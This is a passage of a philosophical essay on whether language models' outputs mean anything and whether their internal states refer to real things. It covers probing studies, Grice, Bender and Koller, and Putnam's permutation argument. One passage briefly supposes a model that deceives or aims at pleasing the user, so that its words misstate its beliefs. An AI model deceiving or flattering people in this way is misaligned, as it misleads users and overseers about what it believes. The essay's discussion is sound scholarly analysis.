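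Probes can often find a chest's state in the numbers that the network assigns to the word "chest", but those numbers may not be the word's meaning. In Alchemy, Li, Nye and Andreas could read a beaker's contents from the words describing that beaker, and best of all from the colour word. With the words describing a different beaker, they did barely better than by guessing the most common result. In TextWorld the information was more spread out, and using the mentions of a different object lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points.

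In these places, the probes find the present state of one particular chest. That state is different from the meaning of "chest", which stays the same when somebody takes out the key. The meaning would have to be something constant from one text to the next, such as the fact that a chest can hold things and usually has to be opened first. The findings about colour words are better evidence of this kind of stable meaning, although they come from a different line of research.

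Researchers can test whether a network has learned what a word itself contributes to the meaning of a sentence by using the word in combinations absent from the network's training. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which a word appears in training only as a subject, and the network must then handle it as an object. Standard networks do this almost perfectly in artificial languages. They did very badly when the new sentences also had a new structure, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the key in the box on the table", but later work suggests that quirks in the tests caused some of the failures.

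The Karel experiment comes closest to combining this kind of test with a probe for world states. Its vocabulary is tiny, its instructions occur in random combinations, and changing the meanings of individual instructions affects what the probes can read. A version for English could take a word like "from", vary everything around it, and test whether the network's record changes correctly each time. This would be worth doing because, in the case of the vanishing hat, the models ignored the "from Box 0" part of the instruction.

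## Does meaning require intentions?

Some critics think that words have meaning only when somebody uses them with an intention to communicate. Even a network that handled the word "from" perfectly would not satisfy them, because a record of what is in a chest is not an intention.

### What people mean and what words mean

Bender and Koller build intentions into their definition of meaning, which is a set of pairs:

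*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

*E* contains the expressions of a language, and *I* contains communicative intents, the things people use language to get across or get done. *M* contains only the pairs (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with the intent to have somebody open a window. Understanding an expression means working out *i* from *e*.

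Bender and Koller define conventional meaning separately, as a relation *C* ⊆ *E* × *S* that pairs each expression with what stays the same across all its uses. The conventional meaning of "Napoleon" concerns the emperor, but a photographer who asks you to "do a Napoleon" wants you to tuck a hand inside your coat. You guess this intent from the conventional meaning and what you know about the situation. Bender and Koller think text alone is not enough to learn either conventional meaning or the relation between expressions and intents.

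The contrast owes much to the philosopher Paul Grice. Suppose a dinner guest says, "It's getting late." The words are only about the time, but the guest means that the evening should end. Roughly, Grice held that a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a response in an audience, such as a belief, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce the response. A guest who secretly sets the clock forward also intends the host to believe that it is late, but doesn't mean anything by doing so, because the trick works only if the host doesn't notice the intention.

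Grice also wanted to explain what words mean in terms of what speakers mean. On this view, "late" means what it does because English speakers have long used it with the appropriate intentions. Word meaning depends on the intentions of a whole community, and the producer of a particular sentence may not need any. Bender and Koller's definition does not rule this out either, since a pair belongs to *M* because people *can* use the expression that way. One could accept Bender and Koller's conclusion about the octopus and still hold that its words mean something.

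### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

In a paper dated September 2025, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue for the stronger conclusion. Their premises are that what an expression means on a particular occasion depends on the intentions and related attitudes of whoever produces it, and that language models have no attitudes of the right kind.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their support for the premise about intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see that it is a baseball bat, so her listeners take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that her statement is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though the situation and all her listeners favoured the other reading.

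Words like "tall" raise the same issue. Sita says that Malik, who is five and measures 130 cm, is quite tall. Her claim is true if she is comparing him with boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Even if many words are not like this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English, and they say that Sita's intention determines which she is speaking. She can't choose just any meaning, because she needs some reason to think her audience will understand her. But without an intention, they argue, nothing would connect her words with one set of conventions rather than another.

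This requirement would be far too demanding if speakers had to think about conventions whenever they spoke, because small children could not meet it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit attitudes. An implicit belief about a language is a system of internal units that correspond to its words and track what those words contribute to the truth of sentences. Sita, for example, has two units for "bat", one for the animal and one for the equipment. An implicit intention is a link from such units to behaviour. If Sita speaks because she thinks an animal is stuck in the window, she intends to communicate that an animal is stuck there.

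### Do models lack the right attitudes?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that models have nothing of the kind. One is that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever meaning the word has in a sentence. That is true only of the initial list, which the model's layers then revise according to the surrounding words. The beaker probes could work only because T5 revises its lists in this way.

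Another argument is that developers train models to predict text, so any implicit beliefs a model has must be about which text goes together. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reject this kind of inference because the goal that shaped a system does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, and people still ended up with true beliefs about many things. Similarly, Othello-GPT was trained to predict moves and developed an internal record of the board.

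Hattiangadi and Schoubye also compare how Sita and a model would explain the way from Jackson Heights to New York University. Sita remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that this is near the university, and those beliefs lead to her answer. The model, they say, only calculates which pieces of text are related and has no memories about New York. Research on the internal workings of models makes this contrast look less stark. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein cite research that traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. A concept activated the same internal patterns in English, French and Chinese, and separate mechanisms put the result into the right language.

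A better argument starts from an imaginary community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on this community's texts would end up with the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so every probe and intervention would give the same results. It is doubtful that such a community could exist, since what people write depends partly on what they mean and what is going on around them. But if it could, no experiment on the network alone could show which community's meanings the model's words have.

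### From a record to something said

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definitions are modest enough that evidence of a model tracking the state of the world bears directly on whether it meets them. Suppose a model reads that the watch is in Box 1 and then completes "Box 1 contains the" with "watch". If an internal record of the box's contents led to this answer, the model comes close to meeting their condition for an implicit intention to communicate that the watch is in Box 1. They would reply that the record is not a thought, because one could interpret a list of numbers in endless ways. But this reply assumes that the model's internal states lack content, which they would need to argue for.

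Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reply to conceptual-role theorists depends on the same claim. A system that uses "and" correctly will move from *A* and *B* separately to "*A* and *B*", and from "*A* and *B*" to each of them. They point out that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages. So the pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if *A* and *B* stand for things that can be true or false, and they think nothing in a model stands for such things. If a network has states that can be correct or mistaken about a chest, their reply needs more support.

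Their condition for an implicit intention is probably too weak. Othello-GPT's record of the board leads it to predict E3, but E3 does not report anything about the board. Similarly, someone may start talking about the weather because they believe the boss is listening, but they haven't said that the boss is listening. The content of the internal state has to at least match the content of the sentence. The two didn't match in the beaker experiments, where T5 wrote the next instruction rather than a report of what the beakers held. The sentence about Box 1 is a better case.

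Even a perfect match would not meet Grice's standard, because a person can notice that a chest is empty without wanting to tell anybody. Goldstein and Levinstein add the case of someone who has ordinary beliefs but knows no French, and who pronounces French sentences phonetically. They treat whether this person has a mind and whether the sentences mean anything when the person says them as separate questions. If one of the sentences happened to be French for "the chest is empty", and the person could see an empty chest, the belief that it was empty would still not influence the choice of words.

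### When is a record a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein look for something simpler than communicative intentions, an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. They propose four standards for counting such a mark as a belief, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the mark is usually right about settled facts that the model should have learned. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that seemed to find an accurate mark, but Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on sentences containing "not", such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a collection of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they had some training on other negated sentences. The probes were apparently detecting something that correlates with truth in simple positive statements.

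A coherence test would have exposed the problem, because a model that marks "Paris is in France" as true should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. Its verdict should also stay the same when someone rewords a sentence. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model should not mark both answers as true. However, a mark for *true and easy to check online* might pass many of the same tests.

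Uniformity requires that one way of reading the mark work for every subject. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false differed even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity partly for practical reasons. If researchers can read a mark only where they already know the answers, it will not help them find out what a model believes about anything else.

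The last standard is use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shifted its mark for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false*, and it then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence the model relied on the mark.

Othello-GPT's record of the board does very well on accuracy and use, and Vafa and colleagues found in tests that the network trained on random games was also highly consistent. Uniformity hardly applies, because the network deals with only one subject. Models that read stories do less well, as with the vanishing hat.

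Representing a situation is different from taking it to be true. Someone reading a detective novel keeps track of who was in the library without believing that anyone was. A model may likewise represent a chest in a story as empty without treating this as a fact about anything outside the story. To test whether such a representation can work as a belief, researchers could present the same sentence as news, as fiction and as the claim of a known liar, then check whether the model later relies on it only when it was presented as news.

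### Beliefs, goals and telling people things

A system's beliefs don't determine what it will say. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs are as useful to a system that wants to deceive as to one that wants to tell the truth, though the two will say very different things. Inferring a system's intentions from its beliefs therefore also requires evidence about its goals.

Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The answer depends partly on which theory of these attitudes is right. Interpretationists hold that a system has them if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, and they don't require any particular internal states. Representationalists require internal states that have the right content and play the right part in producing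 behaviour, so evidence that a model internally represents the state of the world is much more useful to them.

The best behavioural evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that can run programs and edit files. They divide a task into parts, write code, test it and change the plan when something fails. This looks like acting on beliefs and goals. But users set the goals, and an agent may start each session with no memory of earlier ones. Small changes in a prompt can also alter a model's behaviour considerably, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious problem. They reply that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. If the second reply is right, what a model writes could be a poor guide to what it believes.

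An intention to finish a program is different from an intention to communicate. But if the correct explanation of an agent's report of a failed test is that it intends the user to learn of the failure and change the instructions, the agent is at least close to meaning something in Grice's sense.

Millière and Buckner report an argument by Cappelen and Dever that starts from how we ordinarily talk: we say that chatbots answer questions. According to the argument, answering a question requires beliefs and intentions, so if we are right to say that chatbots do it, they have both. This would make probes unnecessary, but a sceptic can reply that we also say a calculator gives us the answer, without thinking that it has beliefs or intentions.

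### Meaning from the community

A language model's sentences may have meaning whether or not the model has intentions. A computer at a railway station joins recorded words into "The 10.42 to Leeds is cancelled." Perhaps nobody intended that exact sentence, but it is still true or false.

The philosopher Emma Borg defended a view of this kind about language models in 2025. According to Millière and Buckner, Borg holds that a model's outputs have type-level semantic content through deference to the linguistic community. A type is a word or sentence as part of a language, and a token is a single occurrence of it. So "The chest is empty" has its ordinary English meaning when a model writes it, because the model's use of the words derives from the community's use. Borg nevertheless denies that models have the "original intentionality" that agency and conscious understanding require. Thoughts have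 original intentionality if they are about things without deriving this from anyone else. On this view, the meaning claim can be true while at least one version of the understanding claim is false.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly argues that a model's words can have meaning even if the model is not a plausible source of mental content. Alternatively, the intentions could be those of the people who build or run the system. The railway's staff presumably wanted the system to make true announcements, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also appeals to the intentions behind a model's design. But a chatbot's developers could not foresee most of its sentences, so their intentions are unlikely to settle what an ambiguous word means in a given sentence.

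Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that words can inherit meaning so easily, but they accept that words sometimes inherit it. They agree that a photocopy of a book keeps the book's meaning. They also describe Sita, who overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, doesn't learn which kind of bat, and later repeats that someone said so. Her word "bat" means whatever the first speaker meant by it, though she doesn't know what that was. They regard such cases as rare. A model's sentences are often new, so there may be no first speaker whose intention could settle what they mean.

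Hattiangadi and Schoubye use what they call ersatz meaning to explain why models seem to write meaningfully. On their account, readers pretend that a competent speaker produced the text, then choose the interpretation likely to teach them most. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which mammal can fly, and it answers "the bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is no fact about whether "bat" in this answer means the animal.

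That is very hard to believe, but type-level content alone doesn't avoid it, because English has both words. Adding a rule that an ambiguous word takes the reading that best fits the conversation would work for the chatbot's answer. But it would give the wrong result for Sita at the window if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that her intention overrides what everyone else can see.

### Finding out which bat

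Experiments could help with this part of the dispute. Researchers could look for internal states that distinguish the animal from the equipment, then set up a conversation in which the latest messages suggest one but the model's record of the situation contains the other. If that record led the model to write "bat", and editing it changed whether the model went on to mention wings or a handle, the model would have something much like what settles the meaning of Sita's word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would then need to explain what Sita has that the model lacks.

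Evidence that a model meets Grice's standard has to concern the model's audience. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues found that models kept track of what each character in restaurant stories believed, but those characters were not the model's audience. A closer test would be to find a model's representation of what its user knows, add a fact to it, and see whether the model stops explaining that fact. A positive result would support the view that the model chooses its words for their effect on a reader's beliefs. It would not be evidence that the model meets Grice's further condition of intending the reader to recognize this aim.

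None of these experiments could show whether a sentence needs an intention behind it to mean something. If Borg is right, a model that failed to track the story and wrote that the empty chest was full would still have produced a meaningful English sentence.

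## Does shared structure make a state about real things?

Several groups have looked inside language models for a record of real places, dates and colours, such as the location of Paris, rather than the fictional chests and beakers of the story experiments. They have found that a model's internal states often have roughly the same arrangement as the things themselves. For example, the internal states for places that are near each other tend to be close together.

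The arrangement of the states matches that of the places, but this leaves open whether the states are about those places.

### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from the Llama-2 family of models. They collected the names of 39,585 places around the world and smaller sets for the United States and New York City. They also collected the names of 37,539 historical figures with their years of death, and dated songs, films, books and news headlines.

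They ran each name through the model, recorded the activity at the end of the name, and trained a linear probe to turn that activity into a latitude and longitude, or a date. If *A* is a table of the recorded activity with one row per name, and *Y* is a table of the true coordinates, the probe's weights are

*W* = (*A*ᵀ*A* + λ*I*)⁻¹*A*ᵀ*Y*

where λ discourages very large weights. The probe's predictions are then *AW*.

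An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 is the score for always guessing the average. On names they weren't trained on, probes of the largest model scored 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States, 0.84 for years of death and only 0.36 for places in New York, many of which are obscure. Probes with an extra layer did little better.

If the model knew only which country a place is in, the probe could still score well by learning where each country is. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. The probes usually put the country in roughly the right direction from the others, but in the wrong spot. They take this as weak evidence that the model has a layout of its own, and that the probe memorizes how to convert "from model coordinates to human coordinates".

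### Colours and compass points

Colour makes a good test because researchers have measured how similar colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) used a standard colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. They placed 18 common colour words in this space using the colour samples that people had given those names. They then put each word into hundreds of matching sentences and recorded the activity of three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

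Words that a model treated as similar tended to name colours that look similar, but the agreement was modest. On a scale where 0 means that two rankings are unrelated and 1 means that they agree completely, the best result was 0.33, and most of the good results were around 0.25. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the agreement was no better than chance. An older system, fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words around it, reached 0.23.

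*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (Patel and Pavlick, 2022) tested GPT-3, a model from 2020, on small grids of zeros with a single 1 in each. The prompt gave example grids, each labeled with a compass word for the position of the 1. The examples covered one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the test grids covered another, such as south, west and southwest. GPT-3 gave the right word 30% of the time, compared with 13% for a random choice among the eight compass words.

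They repeated the test with the whole compass rotated, so that "north" might mean the right-hand side of the grid. GPT-3 did almost as well, at 29%. When they assigned the words to positions at random, it scored 8%. The pattern was similar for colour names and numerical colour codes, where GPT-3 scored 23% with the true codes, 21% with rotated ones and 11% with random ones.

GPT-3 had learned how the compass words relate to one another and could apply those relations to whatever layout the examples in its prompt gave. This is an achievement for a model trained on text. But the relations fitted a rotated compass just as well as the true one, and only the examples determined which way was north.

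### How much comes from word statistics?

Those models are now several generations old. Some researchers have since studied where the structure comes from. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the place and date tests with fixed word vectors like those of fastText. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in a name. A better version uses a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors.

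| What the probe reads | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error | Year of death, R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Llama-2 is clearly better at locating places, but fixed vectors do surprisingly well. Some of the clues they contain have little to do with maps. For example, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt", and names further west are closer to American universities.

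A high score also does not require information about where places are within their countries. A rule that assigns every place its country's average position scores at least 0.96, better than Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2 orders places only a little better than the fixed vectors do. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places. Barenholtz concludes that reading coordinates from a model is not enough to show that it has an internal map, but does not conclude that models have none.

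Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics contain this structure in the first place. How often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues assume the same for years and places:

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*C*(*d*ᵢⱼ)

Here *P*ᵢ is how often word *i* occurs, *P*ᵢⱼ is how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance in time or space between the things they name, and *C* is some function of that distance. They prove that a simple word-vector system trained on such statistics will arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve. Larger language models show the same shapes. The months still form a circle after every sentence that mentions two months is removed, because many other words also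 vary with the seasons.

Researchers can sometimes recover a time ordering without training a probe on known dates. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports that a system that turns passages into lists of numbers contained enough information to put a collection of political speeches in nearly the right order, with more than nine pairs in ten the right way round. But the ordering alone does not show which end is earlier.

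### Three towns or three battles

Suppose a model has three internal states that lie along a line at 0, 1 and 3. Their spacing matches that of three towns on a straight road, with 100 km between the first two and 200 km between the last two. It matches three battles equally well, if 100 years separate the first two and 200 years separate the last two. The arrangement of the states therefore doesn't determine whether they represent the towns or the battles.

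The equation from Karkada and colleagues has the same gap. It contains only distances, so it has the same form whether *d* is in kilometres or years. Turning a map upside down or mirroring it also leaves every distance unchanged, so the equation would predict the same text.

In a probing study, the researcher supplies the labels that connect the model's internal structure to real things. If we replace *Y* with −*Y* in the formula for Gurnee and Tegmark's probe, which turns north into south and east into west, the formula gives −*W*. The new probe is exactly as accurate as the old one, and the model's activity has not changed. Similarly, a researcher who labelled the three points with years would get a perfect timeline.

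A probe's success can't show that the model's activity was about latitude before the researcher chose the labels, though this isn't a flaw in probing.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish relational grounding, which connects representations such as words to each other, from referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it stands for. They illustrate the problem with an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The dictionary contains many links between words, but each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

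### Newman and Putnam

The problem is older than language models. In the 1920s, Bertrand Russell held that we can learn the structure of the physical world from perception, but not what has that structure. The mathematician Max Newman objected in 1928 that, if that were true, we would know almost nothing about the physical world except how many things it contains.

We can see why by replacing the three towns with a spoon, the Moon and last Tuesday. We can define a "distance" that is 1 between the spoon and the Moon, 2 between the Moon and last Tuesday, and 3 between the spoon and last Tuesday. The distances between the internal points at 0, 1 and 3 match these exactly. We could do the same with any three things, because we can define any relation we like. So to claim that *some* relation in the world matches the model's structure is to claim only that the world contains enough things.

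Hilary Putnam made a related argument about language in 1981. It works with any way of shuffling the things in the world, such as swapping Paris with Nairobi and leaving everything else alone. If "Paris" referred to Nairobi, and "is in France" applied to Nairobi and to everything in France except Paris, the sentence "Paris is in France" would still be true.

This works for every sentence if we reinterpret all the words together. If *p* is the shuffle, a name that referred to *a* now refers to *p*(*a*), and a predicate that applied to the things in a set *F* now applies to the set

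{*p*(*x*) : *x* in *F*}

Since *p*(*a*) is in the new set exactly when *a* was in the old one, no sentence changes its truth value. So even if a language model correctly judged whether every English sentence was true or false, its judgments would not determine which city "Paris" refers to.

A common reply to both arguments is that some relations are more natural than others. Distance in kilometres is a real feature of the world, whereas the "distance" between a spoon and last Tuesday is made up. Another reply is that causes connect the word "Paris" to Paris. Putnam answered that "cause" is another word we could reinterpret. His critics, among them the philosopher David Lewis, pointed out that causation itself is supposed to make the connection, whatever the word "cause" refers to. That seems right, but it means giving up the idea that shared structure is enough to make a state about real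 things.

Requiring the relations to be natural rules out the spoon and the Moon, but it doesn't settle whether the state is about towns or battles, because distance in kilometres and time in years are both natural relations.

### Four ways to lay out an Othello board

In Othello, we can count the rival matches. The game begins with four discs in the middle of the board, with white on two diagonally opposite squares (D4 and E5) and black on the other two (D5 and E4). A square has eight symmetries. Four of them preserve the starting position, including its colours: leaving the board alone, giving it a half-turn, and reflecting it in either diagonal. The other four, such as a quarter-turn, swap the black and white discs.

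The rules treat all directions alike. If a move is legal in some position, the reflected move is legal in the reflected position, and both positions offer the same number of legal moves. In a uniformly random game, each player chooses among the *n* legal moves with probability 1/*n*. A game that offers *n*₁ choices at the first move, *n*₂ at the second and so on therefore has the probability

1/*n*₁ × 1/*n*₂ × 1/*n*₃ × …

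and its reflection has exactly the same probability.

Suppose someone has a huge collection of such games but doesn't know which square each name stands for. Black can open with D3, C4, E6 or F5. Reflecting the board in the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps D3 with C4 and E6 with F5. If every square had the name of its mirror image, so that "D3" named the square we call C4, random games would have produced the same lists equally often. The same is true of the half-turn and the other diagonal, so four assignments of names to squares fit the lists equally well, and neither more games nor a better network would help to choose between them.

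Othello-GPT learned mainly from random games like these. Its researchers labelled the squares in the usual way, but they could have rotated the labels and the names of the moves by 180 degrees. Their probes would have been just as accurate and their edits just as successful. But if they had shuffled the names at random, straight lines of discs would no longer have been straight, and the rules would have made no sense.

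Records of games between people may break the tie. If most players open on the same square out of habit, that opening move will be much more common than the others. But this helps only a reader who knows which square the players prefer. The Othello-GPT researchers also made an uneven collection by leaving out every game with a particular opening. A reader who had only the lists of moves could see which name never appeared as a first move, but not which square on the board it referred to.

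### When only one match fits

Most things are less symmetrical than an Othello board, which gives defenders of structure a good reply. Anders Søgaard, who co-wrote the colour study, has developed this reply with several colleagues. If colour words were evenly spaced around a circle, we could turn the circle and get an equally good match with the colours. But their spacing is uneven, so there may be only one good way to match the words to the colours a camera records. A computer could then find that match without being told which colour is red.

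For this to work, systems trained on text and systems trained on images must develop similar structures. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues compared four families of language models with three kinds of vision model. They reasoned that the structures should be unrelated if Bender and Koller were right that language models cannot connect their utterances to the world. They found a partial match, which depended among other things on how common a word is and how many senses it has.

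Yuan and Søgaard make a stronger claim about Othello. They report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised grounding", meaning that a network trained only on moves can identify the right board positions without examples that pair moves with positions. If so, structure alone would have connected the names to the squares. However, the experiments they describe match networks with other networks, not moves with squares, and none of these experiments produced the 99% figure.

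The method comes from research on translating without a dictionary. Two networks process Othello games, and each produces a cloud of points, where each point represents the network's activity after one move. The method looks for a linear map that turns the first cloud into the second. It starts with no pairs of matching points, so it trains a program to distinguish converted points from those in the second cloud, and adjusts the map to make them harder to distinguish. Once the clouds roughly overlap, the method pairs the closest points, calculates the map that best aligns those pairs, and repeats these two steps.

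After this, the similarity between the two networks' activity ranged from 73% to 97%, depending on the networks and the games. But networks can develop similar structures without learning the board. The networks in the comparison had trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still predicted an illegal move 27% to 38% of the time. The networks may have matched partly because they tracked simpler things, such as how far the game had gone.

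Even if two networks matched perfectly, we could not tell from the match which square is D3, since both networks learned from the same names. Yuan and Søgaard claim only that networks learn the layout "up to isomorphism", which means that layouts count as the same if they differ only by a relabelling that preserves the structure. That claim is consistent with any of the four symmetries.

We can work out how much difference this makes. Suppose a method always finds one of the four perfect matches but has only random games to go on, so that it picks one of the four by chance. The correct match gets all 60 playable squares right. The half-turn gets none right. A reflection in a diagonal leaves that diagonal's eight squares in place, but two of them hold discs at the start, so it gets six right. The average is

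(60 + 0 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 18

or 30% of the squares. To do much better than this on average, the method would need some asymmetry in the games and a matching fact about the players, or a scoring rule that counts all four matches as correct.

Søgaard's approach answers part of Newman's objection. The distances inside a network and the distances between colours exist before anyone looks for a match, and could easily have failed to fit. A close match between them is therefore a real discovery, unlike the match with the spoon and the Moon. If it is also the only good match, it removes the choice between towns and battles. But it shows only that two things have the same structure, not that either is about the other.

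Even people who are open to the idea that language models refer to things often accept that shared structure alone does not make a state about real things. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) argues that models may have a limited kind of reference inherited from human writing, but also says that relational structure is "not a substitute for referential grounding". Rhee thinks the structure matters because human practices of referring to things have left traces in it.

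### When success depends on the match

A crack in a ceiling could exactly match the outline of Norway's coast and match no other coast. It would still not represent Norway, and it could not be wrong about where a fjord is. But if a sailor traced the crack and steered by the drawing, the ship's safe arrival would depend on how well the drawing matched the coast.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea builds a theory of representation partly on this difference. He argues that a structural match helps determine what a system's states represent only if the system exploits the match. This means that the relations between the internal states must affect what the system does, and their match with relations in the world must help explain why the system succeeds at its tasks.

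Shea's best-known example is the rat's place cells, brain cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places also tend to activate one another, and a rat may use these connections to plan a route before it moves. If the rat finds food quickly because the connections match the layout of the maze, that is a reason to say they represent the layout. Similarly, if a machine used the gaps between the points at 0, 1 and 3 to decide how much fuel to put in a van, the points would represent towns rather than battles.

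Othello-GPT seems to meet this condition. Editing its record of the board changes its predictions, and those predictions are usually legal because the record matches the position. But neither the games nor the network's success determines which of the four layouts the record represents, since the network would do equally well whichever one we had in mind. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because the four differ only in how we orient the board.

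Gurnee and Tegmark have some evidence that Llama-2 uses the information about actual places and dates that their probes found. They identified a single unit in the smallest model whose activity tracks when songs, films and books came out. When they gave the model a work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", holding the unit at different values changed the decade the model predicted. Switching off a unit that tracks location made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" after text describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in the region.

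This shows that these units improve the model's predictions. But Shea's condition also requires the *relations* between states to matter, and a unit that roughly means "in Europe" could help with predictions about Mount Etna even if the model never used a distance. Researchers could test this better by moving the model's internal position for Lyon towards Poland, then asking the model which cities are nearby, how long the train to Paris takes and when the sun rises. If all the answers changed to fit the new position, the model would be using its layout as a map. Researchers could also check whether the model makes matching mistakes about distance for places it puts in the wrong position.

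Even then, we would have to decide what counts as success. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text. If every guidebook put a village on the wrong side of a river, the model would predict better by putting it there too.

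## Can training tie internal states to real things?

A guidebook that puts a village on the wrong side of a river is mistaken, because guidebooks are supposed to match the places they describe. A language model's internal map could be mistaken in the same way only if it were supposed to match the village, and not just guidebook descriptions of it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can bring this about, and that some current models therefore have internal states about real things. They first circulated the argument in 2023 and published the final version in a philosophy journal in February 2026.

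### From symbols to vectors

Older AI programs combined symbols, such as COCONUT, by rules that depended only on the symbols' shapes. People could interpret the results. In 1990 Stevan Harnad, who also devised the example of the Chinese dictionary, asked how the symbols could refer to anything without such an interpreter. This became known as the symbol grounding problem. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations. Some of these would preserve the shapes of things as the senses receive them, and others would pick out the features by which we recognize a category.

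Language models work with vectors, which are lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text. A vector is less arbitrary than a symbol, because training gives similar vectors to words that people use in similar ways. But this only relates vectors to other vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "vector grounding problem" for the question of how a list of numbers that a network only multiplies and adds could refer to something in the world, independently of how people interpret it.

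Researchers use "grounding" for at least five things, which can be set out for the word "coconut":

| Kind of grounding | What it connects the word to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Coconuts |
| Sensorimotor | Images, sounds and movements that the same system represents |
| Relational | Other words, such as "palm" and "husk" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "coconut" |
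| Epistemic | A store of facts about coconuts |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding solves the problem. In all the other rows of the table, the word is connected to another representation, which leaves open what makes that representation about coconuts. Harnad's solution has the same difficulty, since something has to make an image of a coconut represent coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

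Images don't seem to help tie internal states to real things. Suppose the two islanders in Bender and Koller's story replace their telegraph with a sensorigraph, a machine that turns sights, sounds and smells into electrical pulses and sends them down the cable. Whenever A writes "coconut" and points the machine at one, the octopus receives a second pattern of pulses along with the word, and it soon learns to pair them. But both patterns reach it as pulses in a cable, and if the pulses for the word aren't about coconuts, it is hard to see why the pulses from the sensorigraph would be.

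On the other hand, a human brain also receives only pulses, from the eyes, nose and skin, and people can think about coconuts. So the fact that a system receives only pulses, or only text, can't settle whether its states are about coconuts. We need to know how those states are related to coconuts and what function the states serve.

### A link and a job

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. One requires, as Harding does, that a state carry information and that the system use it. It adds that the information must reach the state through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. Under this condition alone, a state could never misrepresent anything, as in the case of the frog's nerve cell.

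The other condition is that the state must have the function of carrying that information. On the most widely held view, something's function is whichever of its past effects explains why it is still around. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because past hearts pumped blood, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. Learning can give states functions in much the same way if it keeps or discards them according to their effects.

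Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and evolution favoured them because they carried information about edges. They can also respond when no edge is present, as in Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion in which people see the outline of a triangle that nobody has drawn. Since the cells' function is to detect edges, they are then misrepresenting what is there.

### What human writing supplies

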